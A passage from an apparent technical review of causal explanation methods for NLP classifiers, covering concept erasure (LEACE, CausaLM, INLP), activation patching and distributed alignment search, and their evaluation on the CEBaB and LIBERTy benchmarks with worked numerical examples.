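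Every score changes by 0.24, although the classifier ignores the service. The change follows from the theorem behind LEACE, which requires F to have the same average in reviews that praise the service and in those that don't. Before the edit, these averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so any edit that meets the condition has to alter F. After the edit, the classifier's average score is 0.5 with or without praise of the service, so CONEXP falls from 0.48 to 0. The edit has to bring CONEXP to 0 for every classifier that computes a linear score from the representation, whether the original value came from using the service or only from a correlation.

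Erasure is better at ruling out a concept's effect on the predictions than at establishing it. If removing all information about a concept leaves the predictions unchanged, the later part of the network wasn't relying on it. If the predictions change, the network may instead have relied on something that correlates with the concept.

Ruling a concept out is also difficult, because information about it can remain in the representation even when the guarantee holds. In the table, F is above 0.5 for reviews that praise both and below 0.5 for those that praise neither. Guessing "service praised" whenever the new F exceeds 0.5 is right 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary training wouldn't find this rule, because the few exceptions lie so far on the wrong side of 0.5 that they cancel its advantage in expected loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can have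 a high AUROC, meaning that it ranks one group above another well, even when the groups' averages are equal.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) aims to remove the information that linear methods miss. It uses a neural network as the probe and moves each vector along the probe's gradient towards its decision boundary. This removes the concept more thoroughly, but it can make the explanation worse, because a stronger probe also leads to the removal of more correlated information that should have been kept.

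### Protecting the task, or erasing within its classes

Recent work focuses more on what an eraser should preserve. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes LEACE and a newer method, SPLINCE, as linear edits under different constraints. Both require the edited vectors to have zero covariance with the concept. SPLINCE also keeps the vectors' covariance with the task label unchanged.

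That helps to keep a classifier accurate, but it doesn't isolate the concept's effect. In the restaurant example, if the task's label is praise of the food, the two constraints allow just one linear edit, because each review has only two numbers. The edit moves the score of a review that praises both from 0.80 to 0.67, a smaller change than under LEACE, but it moves a review that praises only the food from 0.80 to 2.00. It must keep F's link with the food while breaking its link with the service, so it has to change the rare reviews more to offset the common ones. The average change is 0.24 again.

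A more promising idea is to erase the concept separately within each class of the task. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed that gender can be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses. In their fairness experiments, they therefore trained each probe on examples from one randomly chosen class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats erasure within each class as a separate requirement from erasure over the whole dataset, and enforces it.

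For the restaurant reviews this gives the right answer. F is always 1 among reviews that praise the food and always 0 among the rest, so within each class it carries no information about the service. Only S varies within each class, and an eraser can set S to a constant and leave F alone. The scores don't change, and the estimated direct effect is 0.

Erasing within classes works here because holding the class fixed also holds the confounder fixed. If the class were the star rating, it would be a common effect, as in the earlier example of three-star reviews. Service would again be detectable in F, and the eraser would alter it. An analyst who erases within classes therefore still needs the causal graph to know whether the classes are right.

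### Training BERT to forget one concept and keep another

CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, takes the concepts to preserve directly from the causal graph. Instead of projecting finished vectors, it continues BERT's training so that one concept, the treated concept, becomes hard to read while one or more control concepts remain readable. The control concepts are the suspected confounders. The loss, averaged over the training texts, is

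L = L_mlm + L_nsp + L_cc − λ L_tc

The first two terms are the losses on BERT's original tasks: predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. L_cc is the error in predicting the control concept, and L_tc is the error in predicting the treated concept. Because L_tc is subtracted, the total loss falls when the treated concept becomes harder to predict, and λ sets the weight of this term. Each training step updates a small classifier on top of BERT to predict the treated concept better, and moves BERT's parameters in the opposite direction to make that prediction worse. This is why the training is called adversarial.

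In the politician example, the adjectives would be the treated concept and the politician the control. To remove adjectives from BERT's representation, the program hides all the adjectives in a text, along with an equal number of other words, and the small classifier predicts which hidden words were adjectives.

Feder and colleagues then train one sentiment classifier on the ordinary BERT and another on the version with the concept removed. For each test text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities, then average these sums over all the texts.

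They tested the method on data where they could measure the effect directly. For adjectives, they made the comparison text by deleting every adjective from product and film reviews, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, each expressing a mood such as joy or anger. "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" has one counterpart with "Dan" and "he", and another with "Nia", taken from a list of African-American names. The measured effect is the average change in the ordinary classifier's output between the two versions of each text.

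Each dataset has three versions, to test whether correlations distort the methods' results. For adjectives, the balanced version keeps all reviews. The gentle version drops the half of the negative reviews with the largest share of adjectives, and the aggressive version also drops the half of the positive reviews with the smallest share. For gender, the balanced version assigns names at random. In the gentle version, 90 per cent of the joyful sentences are about women, while sentences for the other moods are split evenly between women and men. In the aggressive version, women appear in 90 per cent of the joyful sentences and 10 per cent of the rest. The datasets for race follow the same pattern.

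| Concept and version | Correlation with the label | Measured effect | CausaLM | CONEXP | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| Adjectives, gentle | 0.4 | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives, aggressive | 0.76 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
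| Gender, aggressive | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race, gentle | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.04 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

CausaLM comes within 0.04 of the measured effect in every row, and neither alternative comes close to that. It also gets the most important comparison right. In the balanced data, gender has a larger effect than race, and CausaLM agrees, while CONEXP and INLP both rank race first. (The published confidence interval for CONEXP in the balanced race data runs from 0.02 to 0.014, so there is a misprint somewhere in that row.)

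The comparison with CONEXP is not quite fair, though. The measured effect and CausaLM both take absolute values for each text before averaging, while CONEXP averages first. Deleting "superb" makes a review less positive and deleting "awful" makes one more positive, so the two changes add up if absolute values are taken first and cancel if averaging comes first. A CONEXP of 0.01 for adjectives is therefore to be expected in balanced data, even with no confounding.

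INLP's figures are far too high, up to 42 times the measured effect. Feder and colleagues suggest that this is because INLP doesn't protect the control concepts, which fits the examples above. But they also trained the classifier on the projected vectors with INLP's default algorithm, so part of the gap may come from the training algorithm rather than from removing gender or race.

### Small effects and two separately trained classifiers

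For race in the balanced data, CausaLM's error is only 0.032, but its estimate is more than three times the measured effect. CausaLM also estimates a slightly larger effect of race in the balanced data than in the gentle data, whereas the measured effect is larger in the gentle data. An auditor checking whether a classifier is nearly free of racial bias needs accurate estimates of small effects, which CausaLM does not provide.

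Comparing two classifiers probably contributes to this. Two networks trained separately will disagree a little on most texts, even if neither uses race. CausaLM averages absolute differences, so these disagreements don't cancel, and the estimate can't fall to 0. Feder and colleagues define a comparison that would measure the size of this effect, using a BERT given the same additional training on the same texts, except that it isn't trained to forget anything. Their tables of effects don't include this comparison.

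A second mismatch affects gender and race. CausaLM removes the concept, but the measured effect comes from swapping its value. Suppose a classifier gives "joy" a probability of 0.6 when a sentence is about a woman and 0.5 when it is about a man. Without gender information, it would presumably give both about 0.55. Swapping changes the probability by 0.1, but removal changes it by only 0.05. On this reasoning, CausaLM's estimate for gender in the balanced data should have been near 0.043, but it was 0.125, almost three times as large. Feder and colleagues acknowledge the difference between removing and swapping as a limitation, and take the close match between the estimated and measured effects as a sign that the method works anyway. The match could also mean that two errors partly offset each other. The adjective experiment provides stronger evidence because its measured effect comes from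 deleting adjectives, which is also a removal.

CausaLM also reports checks for cases where nobody can measure the effect. After the forgetting stage, a new classifier could identify gender or adjectives only slightly better than chance, though it did better for race and topics. Its accuracy on the control concepts fell by only 2 to 10 points. Such checks can reveal that the forgetting failed, but passing them is weaker evidence that it worked. Kumar and colleagues describe an adversarially trained representation that still contains gender in a form the main classifier uses, even though a probe guesses gender from it with 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance. Their analysis covers networks that learn the task and the forgetting together, so it applies only partly to CausaLM, which finishes the forgetting first.

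The hardest case was the topic of a review, which no simple edit can change. With the film topic as the treated concept, the estimate in the balanced data was 0.207 for film reviews and 0.140 for electronics reviews, which is a plausible order. When the researchers added a second topic as a control, the estimate for film reviews fell to 0.190. They attribute the drop to confounding that the first control had missed. Nobody knows how many more controls are needed or what the final estimate would be.

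Even if forgetting were perfect, CausaLM would compare the explained model with a second classifier that never had access to the concept and can learn to use other cues instead. The template corpus contains many such cues, because Feder and colleagues added filler sentences that occur more often with some moods than with others. The second classifier also behaved differently from the ordinary one, with 97.1 per cent accuracy against 92.4 after training on the aggressive gender data and testing on the balanced data. Like retraining on incomplete texts, this comparison doesn't explain the classifier already in use. Explaining that classifier requires an intervention that leaves its parameters unchanged.

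## Swapping activations inside the model

Activation patching leaves a classifier's parameters unchanged and instead changes its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular text on the way to the output. Researchers run the network on two texts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. This shows how much of an effect passes through the copied activations. The method requires access to the network's internals, but it requires no assumptions about how people write, because the causal graph consists of the network's own connections.

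### Effects through a neuron or an attention head

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from medicine. A drug may give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may also affect the illness. To separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through aspirin, researchers would have to give a patient the drug but keep her aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug. Nobody knows what that intake would have been, but in a neural network, researchers can record a neuron's value on the original input and hold it there while they run the network on a changed input.

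The researchers studied gender bias in GPT-2 and other language models, which predict words and do not sort texts into classes. For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of about 13.1. If y is this ratio and z is the mediator, here a neuron or an attention head, the effects for one prompt are:

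total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with z as it was for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with z as it was for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect in this example is 92.6. Vig and colleagues average each effect over many prompts. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through the chosen neuron or head. In the earlier sections, the mediators were other concepts in the text, such as an applicant's education. A neuron can carry information about both gender and education, so its indirect effect doesn't separate the two.

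The total effect also measures more than bias, since "man" should make "he" more likely. If a model had no stereotype about nurses, its ratio for the first prompt would be 1, but its total effect would still be about 12 if its ratio for "man" were 13.1.

To study neurons, the researchers used 2,873 prompts made from 17 templates and 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, the average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 in the same network with random parameters, so the effect comes from training. Copying 4 per cent of the neurons was enough to match the effect of copying all of them. Over half of that 4 per cent were in the word embeddings or the first layer after them.

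The experiment on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and copied only the attention weights from the last word. Ten of the 144 heads had the same joint effect as all 144, although many of the others reduced the effect.

The effects of single neurons in small GPT-2 added up to only 4.0, but copying all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, each has an indirect effect of 0.6, and these add up to 6. Together they multiply the ratio by about 110, which is an effect of about 109. On a logarithmic scale, the ten separate effects would add up to the combined effect. The researchers report that their results also hold for other measures, so the scale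 may not explain the whole gap.

In BERT, a few heads accounted for most of the effect under one method of scoring multi-word continuations, but not under another. A fine-tuned classifier doesn't need such a scoring method because it outputs class probabilities directly, but a few heads may not account for most of its response to gender.

### Copying a state that should have a known meaning

A large indirect effect shows that a component matters, but not what information it carries. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test what a component carries by comparing the network with a simple, hand-written algorithm. If the two respond in the same way to corresponding interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

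The first example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that its algorithm adds the first two, stores their sum at a particular location, and then adds the third. To test this, one runs the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6), then copies the state at that location from the source run into the base run. This is called an interchange intervention. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output matches the algorithm's result for every pair of inputs, and the location for the third number passes the same test, the algorithm correctly describes the network's structure.

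They then examined BERT and an LSTM trained to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The sentences came from templates with complex combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not". On test sentences, BERT was right 88.5 per cent of the time and the LSTM 46.3 per cent. One hypothesis was that BERT first computes the relation between the two object phrases and then uses it to determine the label.

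A simplified example shows what the hypothesis predicts. The base pair is "Every baker eats some fresh bread" and "Every baker eats some bread". The first sentence entails the second, because fresh bread is bread. The source pair, "No student reads any book" and "No student reads any old book", is also an entailment, but its second object phrase is the more specific one. Copying this relation into the base pair should have the same result as swapping "fresh bread" and "bread". The output should change to "neutral", since bakers who eat bread need not eat fresh bread. If the copied state encoded only the final label, the output would stay the same, because both pairs have the same label.

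The researchers sampled 1,000 sentence pairs that the network classified correctly and copied states between every two of them in both directions, which took about a million runs per location. For each hypothesis, they tried dozens of locations and looked for the largest group of sentence pairs in which every swap gave the predicted output. For the relation between object phrases, the best location in BERT was in the fourth layer, where the group contained 383 sentence pairs, compared with seven in the LSTM. For the twelve hypotheses about other parts of the sentence, the largest groups in BERT contained between 55 and 214 pairs.

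This is good evidence that BERT computes something like the relation for some sentences, but weaker evidence about exactly what it computes. A swap also counts as successful if the algorithm predicts no change and the output stays the same, and the group needs only one swap that should change the output. An alternative algorithm that also included the subject noun produced a group of 372 pairs, only 11 fewer than the best. The hypothesis doesn't hold throughout the 617 sentence pairs outside the group, and the method doesn't show in advance which sentences those will be.

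Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined, but swapping activations had the predicted effect at only a few.

### Learning which direction to copy

A concept may be spread over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Copying whole neurons then copies either too little or too much. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The network rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds them, and outputs "true" if the sum is greater than 1.8.

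The hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If the first hidden number represented the first input, copying 0.60 into the run on (0, 1) should change the output to "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the output stays "false". Undoing the rotation gives coordinates that are the inputs themselves. Copying the first of these coordinates instead, then rotating back, gives hidden numbers of 0.60 and 1.28. Now 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 is 0.08, so the output changes to "true", as predicted.

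Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation. It starts from an algorithm that predicts the output after each swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs agree with these predictions as often as possible. The network's parameters don't change. When DAS copies a single direction w of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h_base + (w · h_source − w · h_base) w

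The projection in the previous section set the component along w to 0. Swapping instead sets that component to the value the network computed for another text. The user has to choose how many directions to copy, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number too.

The 2023 paper applied DAS to a BERT classifier, using sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The label depends on whether one word entails the other, and a negation reverses the label. DAS found separate sets of 256 directions for the negation and for the relation between the words, and every swap gave the predicted output. The closest alternative that copied whole neurons succeeded in 51 per cent of swaps. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data that DAS used to learn the rotation.

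The perfect score was misleading about what the directions contained. By learning a second rotation within the directions for the word relation, the researchers could split them almost perfectly into two parts, one identifying the first word and the other the second. BERT had apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. Copying both words also copies their relation, which is why every swap had worked.

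They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random parameters, whose answers were no better than chance. DAS could not produce the predicted outputs in small networks, but its success rate rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the input. When a hidden layer has enough random values, a search can find directions that happen to have the desired effect.

### Unfamiliar states and dormant directions

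A state assembled from two texts may be unlike any the network produces on its own. As with deleted words, the change in the output is real, but it may not show how the network processes ordinary texts. But not every unusual state is a problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS that reserves part of the state for activity that doesn't affect behaviour, and an unusual value there is harmless by itself.

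Combined with another direction, however, it can produce a false result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that outputs its input x. The three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, respectively. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected, and the second is dormant, meaning it could influence the output but is always 0.

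With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, we copy the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs and the second by 0, so the swap adds the average difference, 2, to each. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The copied direction appears to carry the input, but the third unit, which actually carries it, still has its old value. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected unit and reached the output through the dormant unit.

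The same thing can happen in a real model. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", GPT-2 should answer "Mary". To find where the model stores the order of the names, the researchers copied in activations from the same text with the two names in the first sentence swapped. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the model now preferred the wrong name on average.

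| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations in one feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer, learned by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream, learned by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

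A feed-forward layer processes the vector at each position separately, and the residual stream is the running sum of the outputs of all layers so far. Copying the entire feed-forward layer's activations slightly strengthened the correct answer, but copying just one direction within them nearly halved the model's preference for that answer. Most of this effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part, which doesn't affect the layer's output, was removed, so the effect probably came from a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. The feed-forward layer has many disconnected directions because it compresses 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, which leaves at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions with no effect on its output.

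In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the developers of DAS object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because after a rotation of the hidden layer the misleading direction takes the place of the real one. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model. The checks in the table are useful whichever side is right about what counts as an illusion, because a direction is poor evidence about where the network stores anything if its effect disappears when one removes a part of it that the network ignores.

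### How flexible the search may be

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if these maps are unrestricted, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Roughly, if a state still identifies the input, a flexible enough map can itself carry out the algorithm, and a successful swap then shows nothing about the network.

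Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and a linear search will miss any that they store differently. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a more accurate fit. Even a linear search can support several algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes DAS as part of a "what-then-where" strategy, in which researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. Success shows that the proposed algorithm fits, but a different one might fit too. In the experiment with "taxi" and "car", an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first word also reached 96 per cent.

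The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares such methods on four tasks and five language models. One part tests methods that look for the components and connections most important for a task. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best. The other part tests methods that look for a particular variable in a network's activations. The test changes the variable and checks whether the output changes as expected. DAS did best, but it has the advantage of learning from the predicted outputs, which is close to what the benchmark measures. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn, without concept labels, to describe each activation vector by a few features from a large set. Their features did no better than ordinary neurons.

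*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. Methods with non-linear parts substantially improved the search for variables, and combining several methods worked well for finding important components. By Sutter and colleagues' argument, the higher scores in the search for variables don't show whether the non-linear methods found variables that networks store non-linearly or did more of the computation themselves.

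### Whether gender moved the prediction

An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's gender changed a classifier's output doesn't need any of these methods. In the nurse example, the total effect came from running the model on two prompts, without copying any activations. For a job application, the auditor needs only the classifier's outputs for the original and a counterfactual version with the other gender. Activation patching doesn't make that version easier to write. If the counterfactual also describes a different degree, the copied activations will carry information about the degree as well.

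Another problem with DAS is that it learns a direction from predictions about how the output should change, but the auditor doesn't yet know whether gender changes the output. An auditor who trained DAS to find a direction that lowers women's scores might find one that works through a dormant pathway, even if the classifier normally ignores gender. The auditor could instead use the measured outputs for edited applications as the predictions, but would then have already measured gender's effect without DAS.

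Once developers have found an effect, they can swap activations to learn which attention heads or layers carry it, whether the same ones do so in other texts, and where a repair might work. Vig and colleagues suggest using mediation analysis to decide where to intervene to reduce bias.

Swapping activations can also reveal influences that cancel out. Suppose that changing an applicant's gender raises her score by 0.10 through one attention head and lowers it by 0.10 through another. The total effect is 0, so gender made no difference to this prediction, and the auditor can tell her so. The developer still has a reason to investigate, because the two influences may not cancel in an application with different wording.

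## Checking explanation methods against measured effects

Rewriting, matching, regression and erasure often give different estimates of the same effect. To find out which to trust, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one concept and run the classifier on both. The difference between the two outputs is the measured effect, which each method has to predict without using the second text.

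The results depend heavily on where the second text comes from. In *CEBaB*, people wrote it by editing a restaurant review. In *LIBERTy*, a program changes one concept in an explicit causal model, and GPT-4o writes the text again. Prompted rewriting is among the best methods on *CEBaB* and among the worst on *LIBERTy*.

### Errors in direction, size and order

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and making the waiter friendly changes the probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" by −0.3, −0.3 and +0.6. Abraham and colleagues compare an estimate with such a list in three ways:

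- Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their sizes.
- Norm difference is the gap between the lengths of the two lists, whatever their directions.
- L2 distance is the length of the difference between the lists, so it depends on both direction and size.

| Estimated effect | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
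|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15, −0.15, +0.30 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| −0.60, 0, +0.60 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| +0.30, +0.30, −0.60 | 2 | 0 | 1.47 |

The last estimate is completely wrong, but its norm difference is 0. Reporting only one of the three distances can therefore flatter a method.

Toker and colleagues average the three distances into a single error. They also turn order-faithfulness into a score, here called order agreement. For one text and two concept changes, they subtract one measured effect from the other, do the same with the estimates, and compute the share of classes where the two differences have the same sign. If a friendly waiter raises "positive" by 0.6 and a quieter room raises it by 0.1, estimates of 0.3 and 0.2 are inaccurate but still put the two effects in the right order for this class. Random guessing would get half of the signs right on average if there are no ties.

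### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Crowdworkers edited them to change what they convey about the food, service, ambiance or noise, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text for the four concepts, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label for the edited concept matched the change the crowdworker was instructed to make.

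Different people edit the same review differently. In 176 cases, two workers edited the same review with the same goal, and the majority ratings of most of these pairs differed by no more than one star. That difference is small compared with the effect of the food but large compared with the effect of noise.

The star ratings show how each concept affects human readers, and running BERT on the same kinds of pairs shows how the concept affects BERT. The table gives the average change in stars.

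| Concept | Negative to positive: people | BERT | Negative to unknown: people | BERT | Positive to unknown: people | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

When the four concepts change from negative to positive, their effects on BERT's ratings rank in the same order as their effects on readers' ratings. But the change in service raises BERT's rating by 1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 for readers. A faithful explanation of BERT has to report 1.42, even though 0.98 is the correct figure for readers.

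The choice of reviews may explain part of this gap. Human ratings rise on average by 0.91 when a complaint about the service disappears, and by 0.53 when praise appears in a review that didn't mention the service. These two increases add up to 1.44, not 0.98, because each average comes from a different set of reviews. The human averages also cover the whole collection, whereas BERT's presumably cover only reviews held out from its training.

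### Most methods against a simple baseline

For BERT with five classes, Abraham and colleagues report the following errors. The random explainer subtracts one random list of probabilities from another.

| Method | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx (a review with the right predicted labels) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
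| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random explainer | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Approx estimates the size of effects best and nearly matches INLP on direction, but the S-Learner has a lower L2 distance. Results are similar for three other classifiers and for tasks with two or three classes. Approx is nearly always best or tied for best on size, while the S-Learner is most often best on direction. Abraham and colleagues regard this as a poor result for the field, because they included Approx only as a simple baseline.

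TCAV's L2 distance is almost the same as that of Approx, even though TCAV's estimates point in the right direction no more often than random ones. Its norm difference is also close to its L2 distance, as one would expect if its estimates were near zero. A method that predicts almost no change can therefore have the same L2 distance as one that predicts roughly the right change with a lot of random error.

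The comparison is somewhat unfair to CausaLM and INLP. Both estimate the effect of removing a concept, but four of the six possible changes to each concept set it to positive or negative instead. CausaLM did much better in its developers' own tests, but there it estimated average effects. Here it has to estimate effects for individual texts, and it does little better than the random explainer.

### Rewriting and averaging on *CEBaB*

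Gat and colleagues later used *CEBaB* to compare rewriting with matching. They explained three fine-tuned classifiers and two versions of Llama 2, a large language model prompted to give star ratings. The table averages the three distances over all five models.

| Source of the comparison text | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
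| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, embedding trained with counterfactuals | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching, predicted labels (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching, general Sentence Transformer | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching, Sentence Transformer fine-tuned on star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the desired concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Matching, propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

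Every form of rewriting works much better than every form of matching. With only one text, an encoder fine-tuned on the star rating finds matches no better than random ones, probably because it tends to pick reviews with the same rating.

Averaging matters almost as much as the choice of matching method. Averaging over ten random reviews with the desired concept value gives an average error of 0.54, lower than the error from a single review that Approx matched on all the other concepts. The lack of averaging probably also explains why Approx did worse than the S-Learner on L2 distance. For BERT, the L2 distance of Approx falls from 0.81 with one match to 0.68 with ten, below the S-Learner's 0.74 in the earlier test.

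Gat and colleagues describe Causal Proxy Models as effective but leave them out of this comparison, because each classifier needs its own proxy. A proxy trained on *CEBaB*'s human edits would have the same advantage as T5, since both learn from the kind of edits that later serve as the correct answers. A good score could therefore partly reflect how well they have learned the annotators' habits.

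### Texts from an explicit causal process

*LIBERTy* avoids human editors. Toker and colleagues wrote an equation for every concept in three tasks: screening job applications, predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses, and recognising a disease from a forum post. In the job applications, for instance, education has four levels from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and its equation is

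education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

The program rounds the result to a level from 0 to 3. For a woman (gender = 0) with race code 2, age-group code 1 and noise of 0.2, the sum is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To change her gender, the program sets the gender code to 1 and keeps the noise at 0.2. The sum is now 1.8, which rounds to 2, so the counterfactual applicant has a master's degree. The program then recalculates all the concepts that depend on education, each with its original noise.

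If the noise had been −0.2, the sums would have been 1.0 and 1.4, and the degree would have stayed the same. Changing gender shifts the sum by 0.4, so it changes the degree in roughly 40 per cent of cases. The noise doesn't appear in the application, so a reader can't be certain whether changing gender would change the degree. Even an editor who knew the equations would therefore get some individual effects wrong.

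GPT-4o generates each text from the concept values, an invented persona and an outline based on a real text, always outputting the most probable next token. The job applications use 1,235 outlines and 990 personas. The texts average more than 300 words, far longer than the reviews in *CEBaB*. Each task provides 500 texts for the explanation methods and between 932 and 1,317 pairs for testing.

Toker and colleagues explain three fine-tuned classifiers (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5) and two prompted models (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). The table gives the error for each dataset, averaged over these models.

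| Method | Average error | Average order agreement | Error: violence | Error: disease | Error: applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Matching, predicted labels (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching, general Sentence Transformer | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
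| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Prompted rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | 0.65 | – |

LEACE appears only for the disease texts, where a symptom can be absent, and only for the fine-tuned classifiers.

The published table has no random explainer, but one can roughly estimate its scores. Without ties, its order agreement would be 0.5, so prompted rewriting and LEACE are no better than chance at ranking concept changes. Its cosine distance would average 1. In *CEBaB*'s three-class tests, the random explainer's three distances averaged between 0.76 and 0.80. The effects in *LIBERTy* are smaller, which would lower the random explainer's error to between 0.6 and 0.7.

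A method that always predicted "no change" is a tougher comparison. Its norm difference and L2 distance would both equal the length of the measured effect. Toker and colleagues report effects as sums of absolute changes, which average about 0.51. Changes in three probabilities add up to 0, so the length is between 0.61 and 0.71 times this sum, or 0.31 to 0.36. A prediction of no change has no direction, but if we count its cosine distance as 1, the three errors average between 0.54 and 0.57, about the same as for prompted rewriting. On the disease texts, "no change" would have a clearly lower error than both rewriting and LEACE.

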